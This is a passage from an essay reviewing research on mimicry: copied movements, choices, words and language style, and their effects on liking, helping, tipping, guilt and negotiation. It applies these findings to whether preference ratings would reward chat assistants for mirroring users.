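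The control condition is a problem here too, because most people would find a blank face an odd response to a smile. In 2023 Kulesza and colleagues added a version in which the woman's expressions changed at random. Participants liked her more when she copied them than when her face stayed blank, but not significantly more than when it moved at random. With only about 20 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from copying. Even so, participants may mostly have been responding to a lively face.

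If angry users prefer a chat assistant's furious reply to a flat one, they may want the assistant to share their anger, or they may just want some sign of concern. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the furious reply with one that is warm but calm.

*Imagining is Not Observing* found that copying increased liking only when participants experienced it directly. The paper tested whether imagining a partner who copies might be enough, because brain research suggests that imagining a movement resembles making it. Given this result, asking people to imagine being copied is a poor substitute for copying them. The same may be true of preference data in which raters judge replies to other people's messages, because those raters can only imagine being the person the reply mirrors.

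### Delay, detection and weak copying

Researchers who still believe that copying increases liking have offered several explanations for the failed experiments. One is bad timing, which is unlikely to account for all the failures. In Study 1 of the avatar experiments, copying had a significant effect on rapport with a 3-second delay (*p* = .04) but not with a 1-second delay (*p* = .18), although the effects of the two delays did not differ significantly. Hale and Hamilton used the more promising 3-second delay in Study 2, and Virtuo and Trzmielewska's interviewers copied after about 2 seconds. Both delays fall within the 2 to 5 seconds that some researchers consider natural.

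Dislike of noticeable copying probably doesn't explain the null results, because most of the people analysed had not noticed the copying. In Hale and Hamilton's Study 1, 11 of 36 people noticed it when the delay was 1 second, and one of 26 when it was 3 seconds. In Study 2, which used a 3-second delay throughout, eight of 48 noticed. Hale and Hamilton left these people out of their analysis, and Trzmielewska and colleagues likewise excluded 17 participants who guessed the purpose of their experiment.

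The exclusions make it harder to apply these experiments to chatbots. Users may notice copied slang more often than a brief copied gesture, because their own message stays on the screen directly above the reply. The experiments provide little evidence about how people rate a partner they have caught copying them.

Perhaps the strongest reply is that the copying was too weak. The avatars copied only head and torso movements, whereas people who copy each other naturally also nod, smile and make eye contact. Hale and Hamilton accept that adding such signals might produce a larger effect. But if copying works only alongside these signals, people may like the signals rather than the copying.

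Virtual reality is unlikely to fully explain these results. Participants' sense that the avatar was present with them was typical of such studies, with median scores of 4.45 and 4.75 out of 7. In Trzmielewska's study, interviewers who copied postures and gestures in person did no better than interviewers who moved naturally. But the copiers were students with about half an hour of training who copied only every second movement, so a skilled copier might have made a stronger impression.

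### Copied choices and copied movements

In *How choice and motor mimicry affect affiliation*, Wicher, Krumhuber and colleagues (2025) directly compared two kinds of copying. Sixty-three people chose between pairs of paintings while sitting opposite a confederate, who made her own choice a few seconds later. Each participant did this with two confederates, one who usually copied and one who usually did not.

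For 31 participants, the confederate copied choices. Both people looked at the same two paintings, and the participant pointed to a favourite. The confederate then pressed a key on her lap that made a recorded voice announce her choice, so she could agree without repeating the participant's movement.

For the other 32 participants, the confederate copied movements. The two people looked at different paintings, and both pointed with the right hand. If the participant reached across the body, the confederate could do the same without showing whether they shared a taste in art. In both groups, the confederate used a full stop on the picture sheet as the cue to copy, and the researchers did not tell her what the study was about.

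Copied choices raised ratings of the confederate's warmth by 0.78 points on a scale from 1 to 6 (*p* < .001), while copied movements raised them by 0.06 (*p* = .582). The difference between these effects was also significant (*p* < .001). Copied choices, but not copied movements, also improved participants' mood and their ratings of rapport and closeness. Wicher and colleagues report that their 2024 experiments also found a robust effect of copied choices on liking and less certain effects of copied movements.

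The movement test may have missed a real effect. Wicher, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Heart rate synchrony in minimal social interactions in relation to mimicry*, analyse the same sessions and note that the confederate copied with the same hand rather than the mirror-image one, the anatomical kind of copying that made Virtuo less popular. They add that the uncopied participants saw only a slightly different pointing gesture, which is a much subtler contrast with copying than sitting still would have been. The delay of around 5 seconds may also have weakened the effect. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for an effect of copied choices than against an effect of copied movements.

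The size of the choice effect also depends on the comparison. The copying confederate matched the participant on 17 of the 25 occasions when she responded (68%), while the other matched on 8 (32%). Random choices would match half the time, so the less popular confederate disagreed more often than chance. This comes close to counter-imitation, in which a partner deliberately does something different from the participant. The gap of 0.78 points could reflect pleasure at agreement, annoyance at disagreement or both, and only a comparison with a neutral partner could separate them.

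Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the choice group, 13 of 31 both guessed the aim of the study and realised they were dealing with confederates, compared with 7 of 32 in the movement group. The researchers did not preregister the study, and 54 of the 63 participants were women. A preregistered replication with a neutral partner would make the result much more secure.

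It is unclear whether participants felt that the confederate was copying them or thought that she had the same taste. Wicher and colleagues suggest that the effect may resemble the attraction between people who have things in common. Whether participants felt copied is important to psychologists but matters less for training an assistant. If a user likes an assistant better for endorsing their opinion, the reward is the same whether they think it is copying them or shares their view. Experiments on copied choices are therefore the best laboratory evidence for the argument about stance mirroring, at least on questions of taste, where agreement can't mislead anyone about the facts as it can on tenancy law.

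One measure in the study closely resembles preference data. After meeting both confederates, participants had to choose between them on questions such as whom they would like to take to an art gallery. The published test statistics imply that they picked the one who had copied their choices about 69% of the time (*p* < .001). They picked the one who had copied their movements about 61% of the time (*p* = .013), even though they had rated her no warmer. Wicher and colleagues suggest that a forced choice can pick up preferences too subtle for rating scales. If so, comparing replies side by side could reward mirroring that satisfaction surveys would miss.

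The result for copied movements is less certain than its *p*-value suggests, because each participant answered four of these questions and the test treated every answer as if it came from a different person. If each person's four answers had always agreed, the test would have had only a quarter as much independent data, and the *p*-value would be about .22 for copied movements and about .04 for copied choices. The correct values probably lie between these and the reported ones.

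The researchers also asked about competence, which is closer to what raters judge when they pick the more helpful reply. Neither kind of copying made the confederate seem more competent. Participants also did not significantly prefer the copier when asked practical questions, such as whom they would ask for help with an essay.

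## Experiments on helping, tipping and buying

Participants give up nothing when they rate a stranger as likeable, so some researchers have tested whether copying also affects helping, donating, tipping and buying. Psychologists call this kind of behaviour compliance, meaning doing what another person asks or wants. In Hale and Hamilton's review, copying affected helping and donations more consistently than it affected liking, so the evidence that copying works should be stronger here.

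### Dropped pens and donations

The best-known example is a 2004 paper by van Baaren, Holland, Kawakami and van Knippenberg. An experimenter copied the posture and movements of some participants but not others, then dropped some pens as if by accident. The copied participants were more likely to pick up the pens. In further experiments, copied participants were more helpful to someone who had not copied them and gave more to a charity. The researchers concluded that being copied makes people more helpful in general, and doesn't just make them like the copier.

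Measuring whether participants pick up dropped pens has an advantage over asking them for a rating, because they don't know that their helping is being studied. But when the person who copied the participants also drops the pens, her expectations can affect the result, as they can in experiments on liking.

Westfal, Mischkowski and colleagues have planned a direct replication and extension of this work, *Mimicry and prosocial behavior*. Psychological Science has accepted it in principle, which normally means that a journal agrees to publish a study based on its plan, whatever the result. The team does not appear to have published a result yet.

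In *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness*, Rauchbauer, Jank and colleagues (2023) tested similar outcomes in a large laboratory experiment. They paired 180 women with confederates, and each pair took turns describing pictures for 20 minutes. With some women, the confederate copied the participant's changes of posture after 3 to 5 seconds. With the others, she waited equally long but did something different, such as crossing her legs when the participant leaned forward. The researchers call this anti-mimicry, a form of counter-imitation. Using it as the comparison avoids a motionless partner, whom people seem to dislike.

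Participants later watched a stick figure approach them on a screen and stopped it at a comfortable distance, as a measure of closeness. They also rated how willing they were to help the confederate. At the end they received ten euros in 50-cent coins, and the experimenter left the room so they could donate to Doctors Without Borders unobserved.

Empathy predicted all three outcomes better than copying did. The data on closeness to the confederate were about 14 times as likely under a model based on a woman's tendency to take other people's perspective as under one based only on copying. The equivalent ratio was 500 for donations, with empathic concern as the predictor, and about 105,000 for willingness to help, with both traits together as predictors.

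These huge numbers compare empathy with copying, not copying with no effect, so they could overwhelmingly favour empathy even if copying had a modest effect of its own. The best model of each outcome left out copying, and adding it did not improve the model, which is some evidence against a large effect. For closeness to the experimenter, the paper did compare copying directly with no effect, but the data favoured no effect by only 1.3 to 1, which is practically uninformative. The paper's title therefore claims more than its analysis supports.

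The experiment may also have been a weak test of copying. The confederates avoided smiles, eye contact and laughter, and technical problems ruined most of the video that would have shown how well they copied. The computer tasks took 20 to 25 minutes, so a brief boost in generosity could have worn off before the collection. Rauchbauer and colleagues also suggest that anti-mimicry might have benefits, because the confederate still responded promptly to each movement.

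Results outside the laboratory are more favourable to copying. In *The spillover effect of mimicry*, Muniak, Genschow and colleagues (2024) report two field experiments with 460 people in total. An experimenter either copied what people said or behaved naturally, and then the same experimenter or someone else asked them to donate to charity. People who had been copied were more likely to donate, whoever asked, but they did not give larger amounts. The researchers' Bayesian analyses suggest the effect is weaker than earlier research and theories assumed.

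The two sets of results may be compatible. Muniak's experimenters copied speech rather than posture, and somebody asked each person for money, whereas the women in Rauchbauer's experiment decided alone. Copying might make a request harder to refuse but not make people care more about the cause. That would fit the finding that copied people gave more often but not more generously.

If being copied makes people kinder to everyone, as the spillover result suggests, its effect on preference training would depend on how developers collect ratings. Someone comparing two replies side by side might judge both more kindly, so the mirrored one would gain little. When a user gives a single reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the full effect could go into the assistant's rating.

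### Tips for repeating an order

Restaurant experiments can test whether mimicry affects how people spend their own money. *Mimicry for money* (van Baaren, 2003) describes two experiments on verbal copying. In the first, a waitress repeated the orders of half her customers word for word and did not repeat the others'. She received significantly larger tips from the customers whose orders she repeated.

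The second experiment added a baseline, the average tip before the study began. Repetition also brought larger tips than this baseline, so the difference probably did not come entirely from the waitress losing tips when she avoided copying. However, tips can also change from week to week for unrelated reasons.

ABC News reports in *Are You a Good Tipper?* that the alternative to repetition was a cheerful phrase such as "Coming up!" and that copying almost doubled tips. However, the article is somewhat unreliable on the details, since it describes 59 staff members, while the paper's abstract describes a single waitress in the first experiment.

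Repeating an order makes the waitress sound like the customer, but it also shows that she heard the order. A customer who asked for no onions can't tell from a friendly "Coming up!" whether the kitchen will be told. Customers might be tipping for the reassurance that they were heard, and similarity might have nothing to do with it.

A later paper by van Baaren in the Cornell Hotel and Restaurant Administration Quarterly tried to separate the effect of repeating an order from the effect of showing the customer that the server had taken it. Servers in the Netherlands made sure all customers knew they had taken the order, even when they didn't repeat it. Some paraphrased it, and in one case the server wrote it down in front of the customer. Exact repetition still brought larger tips than a paraphrase or a written note. Dutch restaurants include a service charge in the bill, so an extra tip is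 a fairly good sign that the customer was pleased.

This weakens the reassurance explanation but doesn't rule it out. Customers usually can't read what a server has written, and a paraphrase can leave them unsure about the details. Exact repetition lets them check every item.

The distinction matters for chat assistants because repeating part of a request to confirm it would not be approval-seeking mirroring. The reassurance is also likely to be less useful in a chat, because an assistant's answer usually shows straight away whether it understood the request, while a diner has to wait for the food to find out whether the waitress did.

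The waitresses' other behaviour is a more serious problem. A waitress knows when she is repeating an order, and she may also look at the customer for longer, stay longer at the table or smile more. ABC News mentions earlier findings that servers earn more when they smile or crouch beside the table. With only one waitress, any such habit could look like an effect of copying. Random assignment of customers would not help, because the habit would still appear at the tables where she was told to copy. To rule it out, researchers would need recordings of the waitress's manner, scored by people who did not know which tables those were.

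### Sales, service and disputed field studies

Wojciech Kulesza and colleagues have since studied copying in several other workplaces. Hipsz, Muniak and colleagues (2026) summarise this work in *Temporal Aspects of Mimicry and Costs of Mimicry*. In a 2019 restaurant study, copied customers left tips twice as large, on average, as those in the control group. Even a single act of copying, at the beginning or end of the meal, made customers more likely to tip. In other studies, copied people tended to buy more and were more willing to be represented by a lawyer who had copied them.

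A 2022 study is the closest to preference training, because clients rated the service of somebody who had just helped them, much as users do when they click a thumbs-up button. Technicians installing cable television either copied their clients or didn't during visits of five, ten or fifteen minutes. Clients who were copied gave significantly better ratings, even after only five minutes. If the result holds for text, an assistant could benefit from mirroring even in a short conversation.

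Taken at face value, these effects are large, and they come from real customers who had no reason to try to please the researchers. But the copiers may also have changed other aspects of their behaviour, a problem that experiments on persuasion by virtual agents can avoid. The field evidence also depends heavily on one network of researchers. Kulesza co-authored the spillover experiments, Hipsz's paper and the workplace studies, so a replication by an unconnected team would be especially valuable.

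Nicolas Guéguen, a professor of marketing in France, has also published on mimicry, but his work is in question. In April 2024 the journal Social Influence issued expressions of concern about four of his papers, including *Mimicry and seduction* (2009). An expression of concern warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. According to Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author to earn four more expressions of concern* (2024), the notice mentions the reliability of the data, ethical consent and the replicability of the findings. It adds that the investigations remained open because Guéguen had not responded.

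Journals have also retracted several of Guéguen's papers on other subjects. The Journal of Social Psychology retracted one from 2012 after the critics Nicholas Brown and James Heathers reported irregularities in its data. In one table, four of the eight combinations of averages and standard deviations were impossible with the number of participants reported. In February 2025, Perceptual and Motor Skills retracted five more, citing implausible methods and data among other problems. Brown told Retraction Watch in *Five studies from "Bust Size and Hitchhiking" author retracted* (2025) that dozens of Guéguen's papers have the same problem. Guéguen's university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019.

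None of those five titles is about mimicry, and problems in one paper don't prove that another is wrong. Still, it would be unwise to rely on his mimicry results until the questions are resolved. Leaving them out doesn't change the overall evidence much, because van Baaren and Kulesza ran their own restaurant experiments.

### Costs of copying

Copying can have costs as well as benefits, and a customer's tip or rating may not reflect them. For example, Hipsz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Muniak and others in which people were more likely to deceive someone who had copied them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying simply builds trust.

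Copying also has disadvantages for the person copied. In *The Impact of Mimicry Behavior on Guilt*, Muniak and Kulesza (2024) report six experiments with 414 students. They expected copying to relieve guilt, so they first made participants feel guilty. In three of the experiments, a computer questionnaire appeared to crash, and five minutes later the experimenter told the participant that their mistake had destroyed 19 completed surveys. In the other three, participants wrote about a time when they had felt guilty. An interviewer then talked to them about education for ten minutes and either copied them or did not.

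The copied participants felt more guilty, not less. The table gives the effect size *d* for each experiment.

| What the interviewer copied | Guilt about the lost surveys | Guilt about a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Movements | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Speech | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The average effect is 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.62. Only three of the six results were significant on their own, all with *p*-values between .03 and .04, and Muniak and Kulesza describe their conclusions as preliminary. The effects were smallest in the two experiments where both movements and speech were copied. If copying causes guilt, one might expect copying both to cause more of it than copying either alone. But the differences between the experiments could easily be chance, so this isn't strong evidence against the result.

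The interviewers also differed in more than copying. Those who did not copy sat still, answered with short words such as "okay", or did both, depending on the experiment. A livelier interviewer might have kept people feeling guilty just by being more engaging or pleasant. Everyone in these experiments had started out feeling guilty, so the results don't suggest that an assistant would make an untroubled user feel guilty by copying their slang.

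Hipsz and colleagues tested how copying affects self-esteem. Kot and Kulesza (2016) had found that copying lowered it, but with only 21 people in each condition and a *p*-value of .036. Hipsz and colleagues preregistered their experiment, in which 204 participants each joined a ten-minute video call about close relationships. The interviewer copied the participant's words for the whole call, only the first five minutes, only the last five, or not at all. When she was not copying, she said only "yes" and "I understand".

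Participants then filled in a standard self-esteem questionnaire, scored from 1 to 4. Those the interviewer had copied early averaged 2.77, and those she had copied late averaged 2.31, a clear difference (*p* = .002 after correction for multiple comparisons). Those she never copied averaged 2.60, and those she copied throughout averaged 2.48.

Hipsz and colleagues think this challenges the view that copying is a "social glue", and suggest that late or prolonged copying may make people feel controlled or watched. But none of the three copying conditions differed significantly from no copying after the correction. An analysis they had not preregistered favoured, by about 3.4 to 1, no difference between copying throughout and no copying. If late copying were harmful in itself, copying throughout should have done similar harm.

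A change of manner might explain the pattern better. In the late condition, an interviewer who had said little more than "yes" for five minutes suddenly began repeating the participant's words. When participants had favourite phrases, she deliberately used them at the end of each sentence. This could sound like mockery, especially from someone who had not done it before. The experiment can't settle this because it did not measure whether participants noticed the copying or how they felt about the interviewer.

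That missing measure matters most for preference training. If people disliked the interviewer who copied them late, ratings would discourage an assistant from doing the same. But if they liked her and still thought less of themselves afterwards, ratings could reward the behaviour that had hurt them.

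## Experiments and text studies on copied language

When an interviewer repeats somebody's words aloud, the interviewer's tone and attention can change too. Typed exchanges avoid most of this problem because a computer can repeat one participant's words, send another participant different words, and keep everything else the same. Of the experiments on people, these are also the most similar to conversations with chat assistants, which mostly communicate in text.

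### Copied words

*Does it pay to imitate?* (Lelonkiewicz, Pickering and Branigan, 2021) reports the most careful test. It followed up two laboratory experiments from Lelonkiewicz's doctoral research. In the first, participants whose words a partner had copied rated the interaction more favourably (*d* = 0.61) but were no more cooperative. In the second, copied participants were more cooperative but did not give higher ratings. Because the benefit appeared on a different measure each time, it may well have been chance, so the researchers preregistered two larger experiments to test whether the first result would replicate.

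Young British adults, recruited online, worked with a computer program that they thought was another person. The program took several seconds over each turn to seem human. The participant and the program took turns naming pictures and picking out the picture that the other had named. Ten of the pictures had two common names. Three turns after a participant typed "eraser", for example, the program named the same picture, calling it either "eraser" or "rubber". For all ten pictures, the program copied the participant's word in one group and used the other name in the second group, a form of counter-imitation.

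Participants then played six rounds of an investment game. In each round they received 40 credits and decided how many to put into a pool, which grew before the two players shared it. Finally, they rated their partner and the interaction on scales from 1 to 9. The researchers left out 11 people who had guessed a hypothesis and one whose answers made no sense, and analysed the remaining 155.

The first experiment found no benefit from copying, possibly because the partner was completely anonymous. Experiment 2 therefore began with introductions, in which participants wrote a few lines about themselves and received a slightly mistyped introduction in return. The researchers also measured autistic traits, in case people who are less attuned to social cues respond less to copying. They analysed data from 147 people and again found no benefit, whatever the participants' level of autistic traits.

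| Average score | Partner copied words | Partner used other words |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: rating of partner | 5.60 | 5.57 |
| Experiment 1: rating of interaction | 6.15 | 6.27 |
| Experiment 1: credits shared | 25.9 | 25.5 |
| Experiment 2: rating of partner | 6.10 | 6.03 |
| Experiment 2: rating of interaction | 6.75 | 6.56 |
| Experiment 2: credits shared | 25.8 | 26.9 |

None of these six differences is close to significant, and the smallest *p*-value is .42. The result is more convincing because the comparison could have favored the copier. People might well be irritated by a partner who never adopts their words for things, yet the copier gained no measurable advantage.

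The result is stronger evidence against an effect as large as the original than against a small one. The researchers planned for at least 144 people per experiment, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.50. They used a stricter significance threshold than usual because they were testing three outcomes. By the same calculation, each experiment had about a 95% chance of detecting the original effect of 0.61, but only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Combining the published averages from both experiments puts the effect on ratings of the partner between about −0.2 and 0.3.

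So a moderate benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible. For instance, an effect of 0.18 would roughly match the 55% win rate in the earlier worked example, if ratings of a partner carried over to choices between replies. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take nearly 400 people in each group, even with a lenient one-sided test.

Lelonkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants may not have thought of the task as a social interaction. Someone who never sees or hears their partner might attach no social meaning to the partner's choice of "rubber". In the earlier laboratory experiments, participants had at least seen their partner beforehand. If this explanation is right, it doesn't help the argument about chat assistants much, because users can't see an assistant either. But users may talk to an assistant for an hour about something that matters to them, and a task with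 ten names for household objects is a poor approximation of that.

The result also contrasts with Wicher and colleagues' experiment on paintings, in which a confederate seemed much warmer when she shared the participant's taste. Using the same word as a partner for an object such as an eraser doesn't endorse the partner's opinions. The two experiments differ in other ways, including whether the partners met face to face, but together they suggest that people reward agreement more than shared vocabulary.

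### Copied grammar

Copied grammar should be harder to notice than copied words. A speaker can describe the same picture as "The man kisses the woman" or "The woman is kissed by the man", and few listeners would remember which form they had used earlier.

Lelonkiewicz and colleagues describe two experiments by Abrahams and others on copying sentence structures. In the experiment published in 2019, a confederate either copied the participant's sentence structures or did not. Participants who were copied spent more time afterwards helping the confederate with an extra task, but only if they were native speakers of the language used. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory used the same manipulation and found no effect on helping. Together, the two experiments are weak evidence that copying people's sentence structures makes them more helpful.

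In *The power of linguistic similarity for unlocking cooperation*, Matzinger, Böhm and colleagues suggest that people may use matched language as a sign that someone would be a good partner to cooperate with. They could think this without finding the person especially likeable, so there is at least a reason to look for cooperation rather than liking.

If the results for liking show any effect, it is in the opposite direction. In *Does Syntactic Alignment Effectively Influence How Speakers Are Perceived by Their Conversation Partner?*, Schoot, Heyselaar and colleagues (2016) had pairs of Dutch speakers describe photographs to each other in a card game. Without the other's knowledge, one player read sentences aloud from printed cards, with half of the relevant sentences in the passive voice. The other player described the photographs freely. The researchers measured how much more often the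 second player used the passive just after hearing one. The first player rated the second before and after the game.

In Study 1, with 59 pairs, the more a player copied passives, the more their partner's rating of their likeability fell (*p* = .009). Schoot and colleagues suggested that people may like speakers who phrase things in their own way. *Female Fertility Affects Men's Linguistic Choices* similarly proposes that not copying could be a way to stand out in courtship. But in Study 2, with 29 new pairs, the relationship disappeared.

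Study 1 is weak evidence that copying puts people off. Players used the passive after only about 5–8% of the passives they heard, or one or two sentences in a game where each person described 120 cards, so a few unusual players could have produced the result. Nobody assigned players to copy, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Passive descriptions may also have sounded awkward whether or not they were copies. Finally, the raters were reading from cards, so a player who copied them was not copying their natural speech.

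Study 2 also tested whether people copy grammar to win approval. The researchers told the second player to make a good impression through their descriptions alone. These players did not copy significantly more than players who did not know anyone was evaluating them. Afterwards they all said they had tried to impress their partner, but none mentioned repeating sentence structures. Some had smiled or used a cheerful voice instead.

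People also repeat sentence structures they have just read or produced, even without a conversation partner. Much of this copying therefore seems to be a by-product of how people produce sentences. The same may be true of base models.

### Copied language in online negotiations

The most favourable experiments come from business schools. In *Early words that work*, Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur (2011) had students negotiate a job offer by online chat. One student in each pair played the recruiter and the other the candidate, and each earned points for the terms they agreed. The researchers told some recruiters to copy the candidate's emoticons, jargon, abbreviations and grammar in either the first or the last ten minutes of the hour.

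In the first experiment, with 33 pairs in Thailand, recruiters who copied early averaged 6,182 points, those who copied late averaged 4,345, and those with no instruction to copy averaged 4,691. Early copiers scored significantly higher than late copiers (*p* = .012), but the more important comparison, between early copying and no instruction to copy, narrowly missed significance (*p* = .056).

It is also unclear how differently the early and late copiers behaved. The early copiers estimated that they had copied for 35% of the first ten minutes. The late copiers estimated 28%, although the researchers had told them not to copy at that stage. These estimates are rough, but a gap of seven percentage points seems small for a difference of more than 1,800 points in the results. The researchers could not check the estimates because most of the chat logs had no timestamps. The instructions may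 also have affected the results, since the researchers told the copiers that successful negotiators recommend copying but advised the other recruiters to concentrate on their planning documents.

The second experiment, with 24 pairs of Dutch and American executives, had better records of copying. Coders who did not know the instructions counted about three copied expressions in the first ten minutes from early copiers and one from late copiers. Early copiers again earned more (6,183 points against 4,758), and their partners trusted them more, at 5.8 against 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 (*p* = .05). But every recruiter copied at some point, so there is no baseline for telling whether early copying raised trust or late copying lowered it.

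More worryingly, candidates whose recruiter copied them early trusted the recruiter more but earned only 4,867 points, compared with 6,542 for those copied late. If that pattern is real, people put more trust in recruiters who left them worse off. Trust ratings would then reward copying that went against the rater's interests. The first experiment found no such loss for candidates, so the pattern needs replicating.

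The copying in these negotiations also went well beyond style. The coders counted it as copying when a candidate asked "Is this a good time to talk?" and the recruiter answered "This is a great time to talk." Swaab and colleagues sorted the copied expressions by type and found that trust was higher where recruiters had echoed positive words such as "great" and "nice" early on, and lower where they had echoed words of agreement such as "ok" late in the negotiation. Echoing enthusiasm is closer to affective mirroring than to style mirroring, and the candidates may just have trusted the recruiters because they sounded friendly.

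Later negotiation studies mostly measured copying instead of assigning people to copy. *When asking what and how helps you win* (2021) found that negotiators who copied more earned more points, both for themselves and jointly, and that their partners felt more rapport. Copied question words such as "how" and "why" explained part of the advantage. That part may come from asking questions, which makes people more likeable even without copying. *Does It Matter What I Say?* cites experiments that varied the number of questions and found this effect.

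In other studies, the benefit of copying depends on the situation. In *The Cooperation Link* (2019), copying was associated with better outcomes when negotiators were cooperating with equal power or competing with unequal power. Ireland and Henderson, in *Language Style Matching, Engagement, and Impasse in Negotiations*, studied 64 pairs who bargained by instant messenger purely for personal gain. Discover's *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation* reports Ireland's view that closer matching can make a conversation more comfortable but derail the negotiation.

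### Style matching in romance

Most research on matched language is observational. Researchers collect conversations, calculate language style matching (LSM, the similarity of two people's rates of function words) and check whether it correlates with a good outcome, such as attraction.

Niederhoffer and Pennebaker originally proposed, in 2002, that matching reflects how engaged two people are with each other, rather than affection. Two people having a furious argument, for example, can be very engaged. The researchers found that matching could be high whether or not the speakers, or outside judges, thought a conversation was going well.

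Later research by Pennebaker and Molly Ireland found that people matched each other's language style more during the happier periods of their relationship, according to University of Texas at Austin's *What mimicking one's language style may mean about the relationship* (2010). The two psychologists and four colleagues then examined 40 four-minute speed dates between students. In 33% of pairs with above-median matching, both people wanted to meet again, compared with 9% of the other pairs. The link remained after the researchers accounted for how much the pairs talked and how similar they felt.

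Those percentages represent only six of 18 pairs and two of 22, so much of the gap could have disappeared if two couples had decided differently. A larger 2020 analysis of 174 four-minute speed dates found no support for a link between language style and interest in dating. It suggested that people may adapt their language to a date whether or not they are attracted.

The same six researchers also studied ten days of instant messages from 86 couples. Three months later, 77% of the couples with above-median matching were still together, compared with 54% of the rest. But matching was not significantly related to how satisfied the couples were (*r* = .11, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). A user's thumbs-up is more like reporting satisfaction than like staying together, so even the original study provides little evidence that matching earns good ratings.

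One of the six later joined a team that studied recorded conversations for links between couples' language matching and their commitment and satisfaction. In the first sample, of 41 couples, those who matched more felt more strongly that they ought to stay together (*p* = .02). The team then asked other laboratories for similar recordings. After a second sample failed to confirm the link, the team preregistered its analyses of three more. None of the three showed the expected link with commitment, and in one, couples who matched more were slightly less committed.

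Across all 383 couples, matching had a correlation of .05 with commitment and .10 with satisfaction. The correlation with satisfaction was only borderline significant, and it means that matching accounts for about 1% of the differences in satisfaction. These results remove one obvious explanation for the finding about couples staying together, that people who match are more committed. They do not directly contradict that finding, because the team did not test who broke up.

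Matching can accompany bad behaviour. In another study of couples, those who matched more while discussing problems in their relationship were more critical and less caring towards each other, and felt less positive. When one partner was supporting the other, more matching went with more positive emotion. Both results make sense if matching reflects engagement, because couples can be engaged in a quarrel as well as in a supportive conversation.

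### Why matching need not cause liking

Even if all the positive correlations had held up, they would not show that copying makes people like the copier, because liking could come first. People who enjoy a conversation may pay closer attention to each other and gradually come to talk alike. Pennebaker says that people also start to talk like the author of a book they have just read or the characters in a film they have just seen. Readers and viewers can't win approval from a book or a film, so some matching happens without any social purpose.

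Differences in power can also lead people to match language. In *Linguistic Style Accommodation Shapes Impression Formation and Rapport in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2017) varied people's power in instant-messaging conversations and found that having little power made them more likely to adapt their style. An employee may write like the boss because they need the boss's goodwill, even if neither likes the other.

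Shared topics can also raise the score. People use function words at different rates for different subjects, even though these words are meant to reveal style regardless of subject. Suppose Ana and Ben never copy anyone. When they talk about their families, pronouns make up 14% of Ana's words and 13% of Ben's. When they talk about software, each uses 6%. Their LSM for pronouns is 1 − 1/27, or 0.96, if both talk about family, but 1 − 8/20, or 0.60, if Ana talks about family while Ben talks about software.

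The second conversation sounds like a worse date, and the low score would correctly predict that. But Ben isn't interested in Ana's family, and copying her pronouns wouldn't change that. Measures that compare the meaning of people's words have a similar limit. Sagi and Diermeier (2017), in *Language Use and Coalition Formation in Multiparty Negotiations*, note earlier evidence that similar language reflects similar concepts, so negotiators who sound alike may already see the problem the same way.

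People may also have had similar styles before they met. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* tried to separate this existing similarity from matching that develops during a conversation, and considered whether people just prefer speakers with a typical style, which is easy to process. In four-minute conversations between men and women, both sexes were more interested in contacting a partner when their styles had converged more. Men were also more interested in women whose usual style was like their own. In eight-minute online chats, matching predicted men's interest but not women's.

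This is better evidence than a simple similarity score because it suggests that existing similarity doesn't explain everything. It still can't show whether attraction or adaptation came first. A man who is attracted to a woman early in a chat may adapt to her style and later ask to see her again, even if his adapting had no effect on her and hers had none on him. The difference between the sexes in the online chats also makes it harder to apply the result to text in general.

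The best reason to think that adapting does help is a meta-analysis, cited in *Does It Matter What I Say?*, that found people consistently evaluate communication more positively when speakers accommodate each other and more negatively when they don't. But accommodation covers much more than copied function words. It can include speaking at a pace or level the listener can follow, which helps for reasons unrelated to being copied. There are also exceptions, such as *Language style (mis)matching* (Markowitz, 2025), which links positive attitudes towards entertainment to a mismatch between the audience's style and the creator's.

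Anyone who tried to answer the question from chat logs would face the same difficulties. Users may write longer, more relaxed messages when an assistant is helping them, and their style may then move closer to the assistant's. Matching and thumbs-up clicks would rise together even if the assistant had not adapted.

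## Experiments with chatbots and virtual agents that mirror users

Researchers have also tested copying by chatbots and virtual characters, which they can program to copy some users and not others. In an early example, *Digital chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005), a computer-controlled character in virtual reality presented an argument while either copying the participant's head movements with a four-second delay or replaying another participant's. People rated the character as more likeable and more persuasive when it copied them. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers thought designers could use such copying to manipulate people.

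Researchers still cite this result, although Hale and Hamilton's later preregistered experiment with avatars that copied participants found no clear benefit. Most chat assistants have no avatar to copy head movements, so recent experiments have looked at copied language, emotions and opinions.

### A chatbot that changed its style every turn

*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test of style mirroring by a modern chatbot. Brandt and Wang preregistered their hypotheses and had 162 American adults chat for ten minutes with Kagami, a companion chatbot running on OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano model. For about half of them, the model had a fixed prompt to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal".

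For the other participants, a program adjusted the prompt before every reply. It measured function words in the user's last five messages, built a profile of the user's style, and turned the profile into an instruction. If someone wrote informally and sociably, for example, the program might add, "Adopt a casual, friendly, and social tone in your response." Participants did not know which version they had.

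Brandt and Wang predicted that the adaptive version would do better, but participants were more satisfied with the fixed one (*F* = 7.00, *p* = .009). They also found the fixed chatbot more humanlike (*p* = .022) and more personal (*p* = .046). They even thought the fixed chatbot had adapted more to the way they talked (4.14 out of 5, against 3.74 for the adaptive version, *p* = .003).

Rapport (*p* = .093) and trust (*p* = .056) did not differ significantly. Even the result for satisfaction would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for the experiment's seven main outcomes. So the experiment is decent evidence that this method of adapting brings no large benefit, and weaker evidence that it does harm.

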